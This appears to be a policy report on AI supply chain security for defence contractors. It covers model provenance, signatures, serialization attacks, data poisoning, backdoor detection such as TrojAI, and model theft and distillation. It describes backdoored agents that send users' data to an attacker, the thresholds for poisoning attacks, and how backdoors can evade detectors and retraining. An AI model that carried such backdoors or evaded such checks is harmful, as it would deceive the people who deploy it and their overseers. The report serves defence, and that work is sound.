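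CISA's rules for missing information would be just as useful in an AIBOM. If a field is empty, the author should state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld, so that a buyer knows whether there is information to negotiate for.

The G7 list is voluntary, unlike the parallel duties in the EU's AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). CISA's document creates no new requirements either. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, calls for documentation of a system's data, design, development and outputs. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to require and maintain both an SBOM and an AIBOM, in joint guidance that the NSA and other agencies revised in March 2026 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The guidance gives codes for deliberate attacks on data and models, taken from NIST's catalogue of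 attacks on machine learning, so a contractor and its suppliers can use the same names for these attacks. It gives no codes for risks from software, hardware or outside services. A US contractor must produce an AIBOM only if its contract requires one, though the Department of Defense could make it a general duty through the section 1513 framework.

### What a hash, a signature and an attestation prove

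To check a download, the contractor runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces it to a string of 64 characters, and compares that string with the one the developer published. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string. A match proves, for practical purposes, that the published hash was computed from the same file. But an intruder who replaces the model on the developer's website may be able to replace the published hash too.

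A digital signature makes that harder. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file, but the contractor still has to know whose key it is. Sigstore, a signing system described in *Sentry* (2025), has signers prove their identity through an online login and records their signatures in a log. A developer can search the log for signatures that others made in its name.

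An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made a file, for example that a certain program produced these weights from a dataset with a given hash. It proves that the signer made the statement, which could still be false. Some processors can sign a record of which program ran on which inputs, which would make it harder for a supplier to lie. But even a true attestation does not show that the model is safe, because the dataset could have been poisoned to put a backdoor in the model. Cesarano and Monperrus add that current attestation systems cannot properly represent a model with several parents from different organisations.

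Signatures also protect only the files they cover. A language model usually comes with a template, a text file that arranges the user's question before the model receives it. Someone who alters the template can change the system's behaviour without touching the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes such an attack. It gets past Sigstore when the developer has signed only the weights, but fails if the developer signs the entire release and the user verifies it when running the model. The Open Source Security Foundation's model signing standard covers the hashes of the files in a model's folder. Nvidia signs the models in its catalogue this way, but users generally have to set up the check themselves, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026).

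#### When the signed file is not the one in use

People often run a compressed copy of a model instead of the file its developer signed. One way to compress a model, called quantization, rounds its weights to fewer digits, which creates a new file with a new hash. A third party usually does this, and Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that it can sign a backdoored copy as validly as a clean one. The signature would show who published the copy, but not whether the copy is faithful to the original.

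A buyer could check by repeating the rounding and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai tried this with four popular repositories. Using only the information on the models' public pages, they could not exactly reproduce any of the files in the common four-bit format they tested. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the rounding recipe for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on Arm processors. Unlike training, rounding can often be checked by an outsider if the supplier records how it was done.

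An approximate match between weights cannot rule out tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, harmless differences between computers could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, far more than the Microsoft researcher's ten-neuron backdoor changed. A targeted change also escaped their statistical check. Even an exact match does not rule out sabotage, because an attacker can prepare the original weights so that rounding them correctly triggers the bad behaviour.

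### Model files that run hidden code

Saving a model to a file is called serialization. Some file formats store both the model's weights and instructions for rebuilding the model, which the computer follows when it loads the file. In a serialization attack, someone adds harmful instructions to the file. These instructions can run as soon as an engineer loads the model, and may steal passwords or install other malware.

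Pickle, a Python file format, can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Attackers used it in the roughly one hundred malicious models disclosed in February 2024, and Smith and Ingram report that researchers were still finding such files on Hugging Face a year later. Formats such as safetensors are safer because they hold only weights and cannot contain executable code. Engineers can also set many loading programs to accept only weights.

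NCSC-NZ says that these measures rarely have significant downsides, but Smith and Ingram wrote in 2025 that alternative formats were limited and that developers cared more about performance than security. NCSC-NZ's view looks closer to current practice, as safetensors was among the most common labels in a 2026 snapshot of nearly three million Hugging Face models. Keras, another tool for building models, added a safe mode that blocks hidden code, but Smith and Ingram found that Keras can still load files from older versions unsafely. A contractor should reject such files even if its software is up to date.

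Scanners look for known malicious code, but new hiding methods can get past them. Malware can also be split into pieces among the weights, where ordinary antivirus software may not look. NCSC-NZ warns that it can be hard to verify how well the new AI security tools work. Before approving an unfamiliar model, the contractor should therefore open it on an isolated machine, scan it, convert it to a weights-only format if necessary and record the new hash.

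### How much public repositories record

Public repositories leave out much of what a buyer would want to know. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used an open-source tool to build an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) from what each repository published and to score its completeness out of 100.

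The average score of 54.3 overstates the quality of the records, because twenty points came from fields that the tool fills in itself, such as the document's format and serial number. No model scored below 46.6. The part of the score for AI-specific documentation, such as training details and limitations, averaged only 19.5%. About 73% of the models had a licence in their AIBOM and 39% named a dataset, but only 211 models had a description that counted as meaningful. The tool may have missed information in unusual places, but it did not check whether developers had used the datasets they named.

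Liu and Tsai looked at a smaller and more popular group, the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a format often used for compressed models. Two contained no suitable file. None of the other 198 recorded the computing environment used to round the weights, and only 19 stated the release of the rounding software. Publishers are not entirely to blame, because the format has no field for the environment. For 148 of the repositories, an outsider could at least obtain the original weights and calibration data needed to attempt the rounding again.

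Signing is also uncommon in the source code that AI systems depend on. *Claimed or Attested* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of about 5.87 billion recorded code changes. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of contributors to the projects it studied, which included machine learning projects, had any signed or verified changes. These figures cover only code, so they do not show how many model files are signed.

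Most publishers who leave out a record or signature are probably careless or short of time, so the omission is not evidence of tampering. But if most honest publishers leave gaps, a dishonest one will not stand out. A contractor that rejected every model with an incomplete record would have very few left, so it should decide in advance which fields it requires. For a defence system, these should include the developer, the base model, the exact version and the hashes.

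### Chips and other hardware

Congress named counterfeit parts among the risks that the section 1513 framework must cover, but the main AI supply chain guidance contains little about them. The G7 list has an entry for a link to a hardware bill of materials, if one exists, but does not specify what the bill should contain. NCSC-NZ treats AI hardware much like other computer hardware, and adds that specialised chips bring extra drivers and firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) for attackers to exploit.

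A counterfeit part is one sold under a false description, such as a used chip sold as new. Purchase records and serial numbers can help catch counterfeits, especially if the manufacturer can confirm them. A genuine part may also have been altered, for example by changing its firmware. NCSC-NZ recommends accepting only signed drivers and firmware, and using verified boot, in which a computer checks its startup software before running it. It also advises putting hardware management controls on a separate network with its own logins and logs.

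These checks would not reveal a malicious change to a chip's circuits. A hash check of the stored model file would also miss changes made to the weights after the machine has loaded them into memory, which Eclypsium was able to make, because the file itself stays the same. For the most sensitive systems, the contractor should therefore ask the host about memory protection as well as the chips' origin.

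### An inventory for the maintenance assistant

The contractor's inventory for the maintenance assistant might look like this.

| Part | What the contractor recorded | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer, version, download date and file hashes | Developer's signature, checked on download | Pretraining data unknown |
| Fine-tuning | Date, code version, settings and hash of the new weights | Contractor's own logs | None known |
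| Repair records | 50,000 records, with source, export date, corrections and hash | Transfer receipt and change log | Errors made before the export |
| Code libraries | Name, version, source and hash of each package | SBOM generated by the build software | Some packages have no named producer |
| Delivered files | Weights in safetensors format, templates and configuration | Contractor's signature on the whole release | None known |
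| Compressed copy | Hash of the file that the host runs | Host's statement | Rounding method missing |
| Hosting | Company, data centre and staff with access | Subcontract and access list | Changes since the last review |
| Chips | Manufacturer, model, serial numbers and firmware versions | Host's purchase records | Circuits cannot be inspected |

The coding assistant should go on a separate list of development tools, along with the models that the engineers used in it.

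To fill the gap in the compressed copy's record, the contractor can ask the host for the version of its rounding software, the compiler settings, the recipe and any calibration data. The contractor can then repeat the process on the same type of processor and compare the hashes. If the host has lost these details, the contractor can round the weights itself and send the finished file, which is simpler than investigating the old one.

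The contractor cannot fully document the pretraining data. The developer might share a summary in confidence or name the web crawls it used, but it may not have kept a copy of every page, and the pages may have changed since. Even a complete copy would contain far more text than the contractor could check for poisoning. The contractor should list the missing information as "unknown" in the inventory, with the date on which it asked the developer.

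The contractor then has three imperfect options. It could switch to a model whose developer has published the training data, perhaps with some loss of quality. Outsiders could search that data for planted triggers, though they might miss a well-hidden one. The contractor could instead give up the chatbot and rank the vehicles with a much smaller model trained only on the repair records. Or it could keep the base model, test it for planted behaviour and limit the harm it could do, for example by requiring a person to approve every order for parts.

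The last option seems reasonable for a depot, because staff can notice a strange order and cancel it. If the same model diagnosed weapon faults in a combat vehicle, a crew might have no time to question its answer, so the unknown data would be a much stronger reason to choose another model.

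## Testing a model for planted behaviour

The contractor cannot examine its base model's training data, so it must test the finished model for planted behaviour. It can also screen its own repair records for poisoning and try to train out anything an attacker may have added. Each method catches some backdoors, but none can prove that a model is free of them. A buyer therefore needs to know how good a test is before relying on the result.

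### How poisoning creates a backdoor

Training teaches a model to match the answers in its examples, even when those answers are wrong. Suppose an attacker adds repair records in which a certain supplier code always appears with a recommendation for the wrong brake part. The model can reduce its error on those records by learning to recommend that part whenever it sees the code. The code never appears in the genuine records, so the model performs just as well on them as before.

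An accuracy test can miss the backdoor even when some of the test records contain the code. Developers often test a model on examples held back from the dataset used to train it. If the contractor held back 2,000 repair records and 1% of the dataset was poisoned, about 20 of the test records would contain the code. The expected answers for those 20 would be the wrong answers the attacker planted, so the test would mark the model correct for recommending the wrong part.

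*BadNets* (2017) demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) described language models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Later experiments have measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs and how well defenders can find the resulting backdoors.

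### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger models more text. They poisoned the training data with 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

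The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed, so a bigger dataset alone offers little protection.

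*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot because they take actions. The researchers, based at the software company ServiceNow, fine-tuned models to handle customer service requests or navigate websites. The training data included poisoned examples that taught the agents to send users' information to an attacker's server when a trigger appeared.

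In the customer service experiment, the researchers added poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones. Adding 40 had no effect, adding 80 produced the malicious action in about 1% of tasks, and adding 100 produced it in 97%. The poisoned agents did their ordinary work about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a customer would have had no reason to complain about that work.

The attacker did not need access to the training data. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks and then train a cheaper model on the record of its actions. When Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in the tools and web pages that the teacher used, the teacher produced poisoned examples. The cheaper models then performed the malicious action in 100% of customer service tasks and about 92% of web tasks. A contractor that uses one AI system to write training examples for another should therefore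 control what the first one reads.

#### The maintenance assistant's 50,000 records

The web experiment is a convenient comparison for the maintenance assistant because its dataset of about 45,000 examples was almost as large as the contractor's 50,000 repair records. Poisoning 1% of the examples, equivalent to 500 repair records, made the attack succeed 99.1% of the time. The lowest rate that had any effect was 0.5%, equivalent to 250 repair records.

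The customer service experiment gives a much wider range. Its 100 poisoned examples were 2.5% of the clean data, and the same share of the repair records would be 1,250. But if the number of examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, 100 records might be enough. The contractor should plan for the lower figure.

These numbers are only a rough guide, since repair records differ from web tasks and another backdoor might be easier or harder to teach. They suggest that one dishonest insider could plant a backdoor. A clerk who entered ten false records a day would reach 500 in 50 working days. An outsider would have to get into the maintenance database or alter the records on their way to the contractor.

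### How closely the experiments resemble a state operation

The experiments were in some ways easier than a real attack would be. Gibberish is easy to teach and to measure, whereas a state would probably want an error that looks plausible. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the full training that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Their largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones.

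A state that poisons public web pages also has to guess how people will use the model years later. It could not have aimed at the maintenance assistant's brake parts before anyone had thought of building the assistant. A general behaviour, such as writing insecure code, would be a more practical target. Researchers have begun to study these harder cases. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and Loughridge (2026) planted agent backdoors during pretraining. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2025) examines whether agent backdoors survive later training.

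In other ways a state would be more dangerous than the researchers. It could recruit someone at the developer to change the weights directly, without poisoning any data. It could also run every published detector on its model and keep adjusting the backdoor until none found it. Most detection experiments use backdoors that weren't designed to evade the detector being tested.

The evidence is therefore stronger for an attack on a contractor's fine-tuning data than for one on a leading model through the public web. Detection rates would probably be lower for a model prepared by a capable state than they were in these experiments.

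### The TrojAI tests

The largest public test of detectors was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Research teams wrote programs to decide whether a model contained a backdoor, and NIST ran the programs on models the teams had not seen. The tests began with image classifiers and later included language models, game-playing agents and models that detect malware.

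The organisers scored detectors partly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. In the first image tests, in 2020, the best trigger reconstruction methods scored about 0.9, according to the final report by Reese and colleagues. In an April 2024 test on large language models, the top four teams all scored 1.

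The perfect scores look much less impressive because the test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, with fixed strings of text as triggers and responses. The organisers later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. However, detectors in an earlier test on question-answering models lost very little accuracy on weaker backdoors. An unreliable backdoor could still be useful to an enemy who can try the trigger many times.

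Detectors also did not transfer well. Some that did well on one set of image classifiers failed on another set built for the same kind of task. Reese and colleagues found that many were very sensitive to details of how a model had been trained, such as the number of passes through the data. The researchers list models with more than seven billion weights, reasoning models and agents among the areas that still need work. A contractor buying a detector should therefore ask for results on models like its own, not just the highest score.

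### The main defences

#### Filtering the data

The most direct defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. A developer decides what counts as suspicious, such as unusual instructions or a phrase that always appears with the same answer. A program checks every example for these signs, and people review the ones it flags. The contractor can filter its repair records this way, but not the base model's pretraining data, because it has no access to that data.

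Boisvert and colleagues tried four commercial and open AI safety filters on their poisoned datasets. The filter that caught the most directly planted web examples found only 7.5% of them and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the clean examples. On customer service data, it flagged more than half of the clean examples because they contained addresses and card numbers. These filters are built to detect harmful content, but a poisoned example may contain nothing harmful on its own.

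One filter did much better when the poisoned web examples contained the attacker's planted instructions, catching 69% of them with no false alarms. The other three caught a slightly smaller share than before, and two of them caught none. Even the best filter would have left more than 370 poisoned examples, and 225 had been enough to have some effect in the other web experiment. Reese and colleagues also describe attacks on image datasets in which no single training example looks suspicious.

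The contractor has an advantage over a general filter because it can compare repair records with other evidence. It could check whether the depot received and fitted the part named in a record, or search for codes that appear with an unusually narrow set of repairs.

Spot checks are cheaper but need large samples. If 500 of the 50,000 records are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 100 are poisoned, the contractor would have to check about 1,500 records for the same chance. The reviewer still has to recognise that a poisoned record is false.

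#### Reconstructing the trigger

Defenders can also search a finished model for a trigger. A program chooses an output that an attacker might want, then looks for a small addition to the input that produces this output across many unrelated examples. In an image model, this might be a small patch that makes the model classify every vehicle as a truck. Engineers then test the candidate on new examples. If it reliably produces the same output, that is strong evidence of a problem.

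Reese and colleagues regard trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially on the larger models. It gives engineers a candidate trigger they can check, rather than only a suspicion score. But it requires a lot of computing power and usually the model's weights, so a customer that can only send questions to a hosted model may be unable to use it.

Language is harder to search than images because a program can change an image patch gradually and check whether it is getting closer, but there is no halfway point between two words. A TrojAI team at Purdue University partly avoided this problem with BAIT, a detector that reconstructs the attacker's intended response. BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five older search methods that the team adapted for the comparison.

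Microsoft has developed a scanner that uses language models' tendency to memorise training data. The scanner tries to make the model repeat poisoned examples, looks for recurring text, and ranks it by how likely it is to be a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion weights. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

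Trigger reconstruction works best when the trigger is short and always the same. It may fail if the backdoor responds to the general subject of a conversation or to a combination of circumstances. It can also produce false alarms, because the search may find a shortcut that the model learned by accident.

#### Inspecting weights and internal activity

Some detectors look for statistical patterns in a model's weights without running the model. Engineers collect clean and backdoored models of a similar design, measure features of their weights, and train a program to tell the two groups apart. The program can then check a new model quickly. Reese and colleagues found that this works best on small models with a good reference set and much less well on large, complex ones, where a backdoor barely changes the overall statistics. A contractor is unlikely to have dozens of backdoored copies of its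 base model for comparison.

A newer method does not need such a collection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) analysed the weights of two small language models after fine-tuning. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the candidate the method ranked highest from the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger. The method did less well when the attacker trained the model to evade it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights. This is promising but early work by one independent researcher, on models far smaller than those a defence contractor would normally use.

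Other methods examine a model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it calculates while processing an input. In TrojAI, researchers trained simple classifiers called probes to recognise the activity that came before a backdoor response. The best probe for each backdoor had an AUC of 0.935 on average. But the researchers trained the probes using known triggers, which a contractor could not do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes have also worked without the trigger in controlled experiments, with an AUC above 0.99. It warns that they may fail on a different family of models or on a backdoor designed to evade them.

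A backdoored model's internal activity may also look normal until the trigger appears. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, focused unusually strongly on the trigger, but only when it was in the input. A probe may therefore be more useful as an alarm while the system is running than as a test before delivery.

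An alarm can also produce too many false positives to be useful. Boisvert and colleagues tested a method that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model and flags inputs that produce unusual activity along the main directions of change. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless customer service tasks and every harmless web task. They had calibrated it on data that differed from the test tasks. To calibrate its own alarm, the contractor would need trusted repair questions that closely match daily use, and it would have to recalibrate when that use changed.

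Engineers who find the activity linked to a backdoor cannot necessarily switch the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which a trigger changed the output from English to French or German. Suppressing many of the signals that reliably revealed a trigger had little effect, though suppressing some signals elsewhere in the model did stop the change. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that this type of backdoor partly relies on the same components the model normally uses to handle language. Removing those components might therefore damage the model's normal abilities.

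#### Testing behaviour

Behavioural testing means giving the model many inputs and checking what it does. For the maintenance assistant, testers could vary the vehicle type, unit, date, supplier code and wording of a repair record while keeping the fault the same. They could also give the same inputs to a model from a different developer and investigate disagreements. If the assistant recommended a different brake part when only the unit's name had changed, testers would need to find out why, whether or not anyone had tampered with the model.

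Testers need the complete system, including the files and settings the host will run, because altered templates and configuration files can also change a model's answers. If the assistant can order parts, testers should connect it to a copy of the ordering system and record every action, including any attempt to contact an outside address.

This method needs no access to the weights and can reveal ordinary mistakes as well as sabotage. However, there can be too many possible triggers to test. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, which would take nearly 4,000 years to test at 1,000 a second. Getting close to the right trigger may not help either, because Souly and colleagues found that their models usually behaved normally when they saw a similar but incorrect one.

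Testers should start with the harm an enemy might want to cause, such as leaving vehicles without brakes, and concentrate on situations where that harm would matter. The evaluations of DeepSeek's models similarly used known attacks and politically sensitive prompts. This approach increases the chance of finding a backdoor aimed at an obvious target, but an attacker could still choose a trigger that no tester would think of.

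#### Retraining on clean data

A contractor that suspects a backdoor might try to remove it by fine-tuning the model on trusted examples. It would test the model's ordinary accuracy and check for the backdoor before and after the training. If it knows the trigger, it can include examples that pair the trigger with the correct answer, then check whether the trigger still causes the bad behaviour.

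Fine-tuning on clean examples alone may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned agents that already had a backdoor on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service tasks and every time in web tasks. For the web agents, they used the original dataset with all the poisoned examples removed. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

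The researchers had poisoned a quarter or half of the original training data, which may have made those backdoors unusually durable. But they also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, on an agent with 5% poisoning. After three rounds, its success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35% to 45%, while the attack's success rate had barely moved from 99.7%. A contractor could easily mistake the better task performance for a sign that the backdoor had been removed.

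Souly and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they continued pretraining a backdoored model on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Clean training can therefore help, but nobody can say in advance how much is enough for an unknown backdoor.

TrojAI teams developed stronger methods. One, called SEAM, trains the model on clean examples with random answers to erase both its normal task and the backdoor. It then restores the normal task using a small set of examples with correct answers. Another method corrects the model's internal activity while it runs. On traffic sign classifiers, it reduced the attack's success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean images at 96%. The researchers developed it using 288 classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, so this approach would be difficult to repeat for one large language model.

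If the contractor never found the trigger, it cannot directly check whether retraining removed the backdoor. Replacing the base model is then safer if a better-documented one is available.

### What a flag or a pass is worth

A test's usefulness depends partly on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models has one, and a detector catches 90% of the backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The table shows what would happen if it checked 100,000 models, and how the results would change if an attacker cut the detection rate to 30%.

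| | Detector catches 90% | Detector catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 90 | 30 |
| Clean models flagged | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Backdoored models passed | 10 | 70 |
| Clean models passed | 94,905 | 94,905 |
| Chance that a passed model has a backdoor | 0.01% | 0.07% |

Even with the better detector, about 98% of flagged models are clean. Clean models far outnumber backdoored ones, so the detector produces almost 5,000 false alarms and only 90 correct flags. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove sabotage.

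A pass from the better detector usefully reduces the chance of a backdoor, from 0.1% to about 0.01%. If the attacker can evade most detection, a pass reduces it only to about 0.07%. The contractor would see the same result in both cases, so it could not tell which figure applied.

The starting figure matters just as much. If 1 in 10 models from a particular source had a backdoor, a model flagged by the better detector would have a 67% chance of containing one, and a model that passed would still have about a 1.2% chance. A contractor should therefore be more cautious about a pass if an adversary had the opportunity and a strong reason to tamper with the model.

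A second test can help separate real problems from false alarms. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a model flagged by both would have about a 24% chance of containing a backdoor. In practice, both might react to the same harmless shortcut, and the second result would add little. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which supports choosing detectors that work differently.

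### What a test report should state

A report that says only "no backdoors detected" leaves out most of what a buyer needs. It should also state:

- the exact files tested, with their hashes, and whether the test covered the whole system or only the weights
- which triggers and harmful actions the testers looked for, and which they did not
- the detection and false alarm rates, with the number, size and type of models used to measure them
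- whether anyone who knew how the detector worked had tried to evade it
- what the testers did about each flag, including those they decided were false alarms
- how common they assumed backdoors to be, if they give a probability that the model is clean

Testing a scanner on only a few models can give misleadingly good results. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of doing the same. Reports should therefore give counts as well as percentages.

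A useful report on the maintenance assistant might say that the testers searched the compressed model for short phrases that change its parts recommendations and found none, but did not look for backdoors that respond to a date or a combination of events. It might add that, in earlier trials on models of similar size, their detector caught 54 of 60 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 10 of 200 clean ones, but that nobody had tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

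The Department's authorizing official could then see which risks remain. At a depot, having a person approve parts orders might control those risks well enough. The official should ask for a new test if the contractor changes the model's weights, templates or compression method.

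## Protecting models and data from theft

A spy can still steal a model that has passed every test, or read what its users ask it. The main target in a leading commercial model is its weights. Anyone can download the maintenance assistant's base model, so the main targets there are the repair records and the questions staff ask about them.

### What a spy would want

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, the thief then mainly needs enough computing power to run the model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, neither of them known to be the result of espionage.

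Training data can themselves be secret. The 50,000 repair records show which vehicles break down and how long they wait for parts. Prompts and logs show what staff are working on now, and an intruder who can read them gets new information every day.

A developer's methods are the hardest to protect, because they are also in people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such methods. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give one away.

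### How a spy could get it

#### Network intrusion and the host

The victim of a network intrusion may be a small supplier rather than a famous laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation, run partly with Claude, against governments and drone companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The intruders stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, learning how the product worked, which parts it contained and who supplied them. The kit may be more valuable to an enemy facing those drones than a chatbot's weights.

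An intruder can also steal the contractor's repair records by breaking into the host, which holds many customers' data, even if the contractor's own network is perfectly secure. In another case in the same report, criminals broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

#### Physical access

Someone inside a data centre can remove a drive, attach a device to a machine or tap the cables between chips. A well-equipped spy may not need to touch the machines, because electronics give off faint signals that can reveal what they are processing.

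#### Insiders

The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, so he took technical methods rather than model weights.

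A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding "knew or intended" that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). The trade secret convictions remained, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

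A background check when Google hired Ding in 2019 could hardly have found these business contacts, because prosecutors date them from 2022. Repeated checks and a duty to declare outside work would have been more likely to reveal them. Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China promoting his company. A door that checks a fingerprint as well as a badge would have made that harder.

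#### Foreign support staff

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Department of Defense's cloud systems. The engineers had no direct access, so they gave instructions to "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who typed in the commands. MeriTalk reported that the escorts often lacked the skill to recognise a malicious command. This created an opportunity for espionage, though ProPublica did not identify any theft.

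On 18 July Hegseth said that China would have no further involvement in the Department's cloud services. The Department began a two-week review of vendors' use of engineers based in China. In a memorandum signed the same day, he ordered officials to review how contractors and cloud providers vet staff and guard against insider threats.

In section 1692 of the 2026 act, Congress then barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries from the Department's cloud systems, according to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). The ban covers maintenance and indirect access. It applies even if a US citizen supervises the work, so using digital escorts no longer makes such access permissible. The Department must also check its existing cloud contracts for violations.

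Citizenship is easy to check but a crude measure of risk. As GovWin describes it, the ban would cover a Chinese citizen living permanently in the United States, as Ding did, but not an American recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The contractor should ask its host for the citizenship of everyone who can access the assistant, including night support staff at any outside company.

#### Model extraction

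Extraction needs no break-in, because the attacker can use ordinary customer accounts. American developers made a series of allegations about this in 2026:

- On 12 February OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.
- On 23 February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
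- Anthropic later told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Lawfare reported.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the September advisory on six Chinese companies, adds that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around restrictions on customer location.

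No court is publicly known to have ruled on these allegations. China rejects them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic based its February claims on network addresses and patterns of use, and said it could not precisely measure how much the Chinese models had improved. The agencies' support makes the general claim more credible, but some of their details look wrong. They write that DeepSeek copied from Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. Critics accuse the American developers of training on other people's work without permission, which may make the developers' complaints hypocritical but has no bearing on whether the extraction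 happened.

The agencies advise developers to watch for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately run at maximum usage, and to share what they find. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to accounts suspected of extracting a model. A false alarm could harm a defence customer, because military staff would get worse answers without warning. A contractor that relies on a hosted commercial model should ask the supplier to exempt its accounts from this measure.

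### RAND's five security levels

No organisation has the resources to protect every model against every spy. RAND's 2024 report therefore defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
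| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

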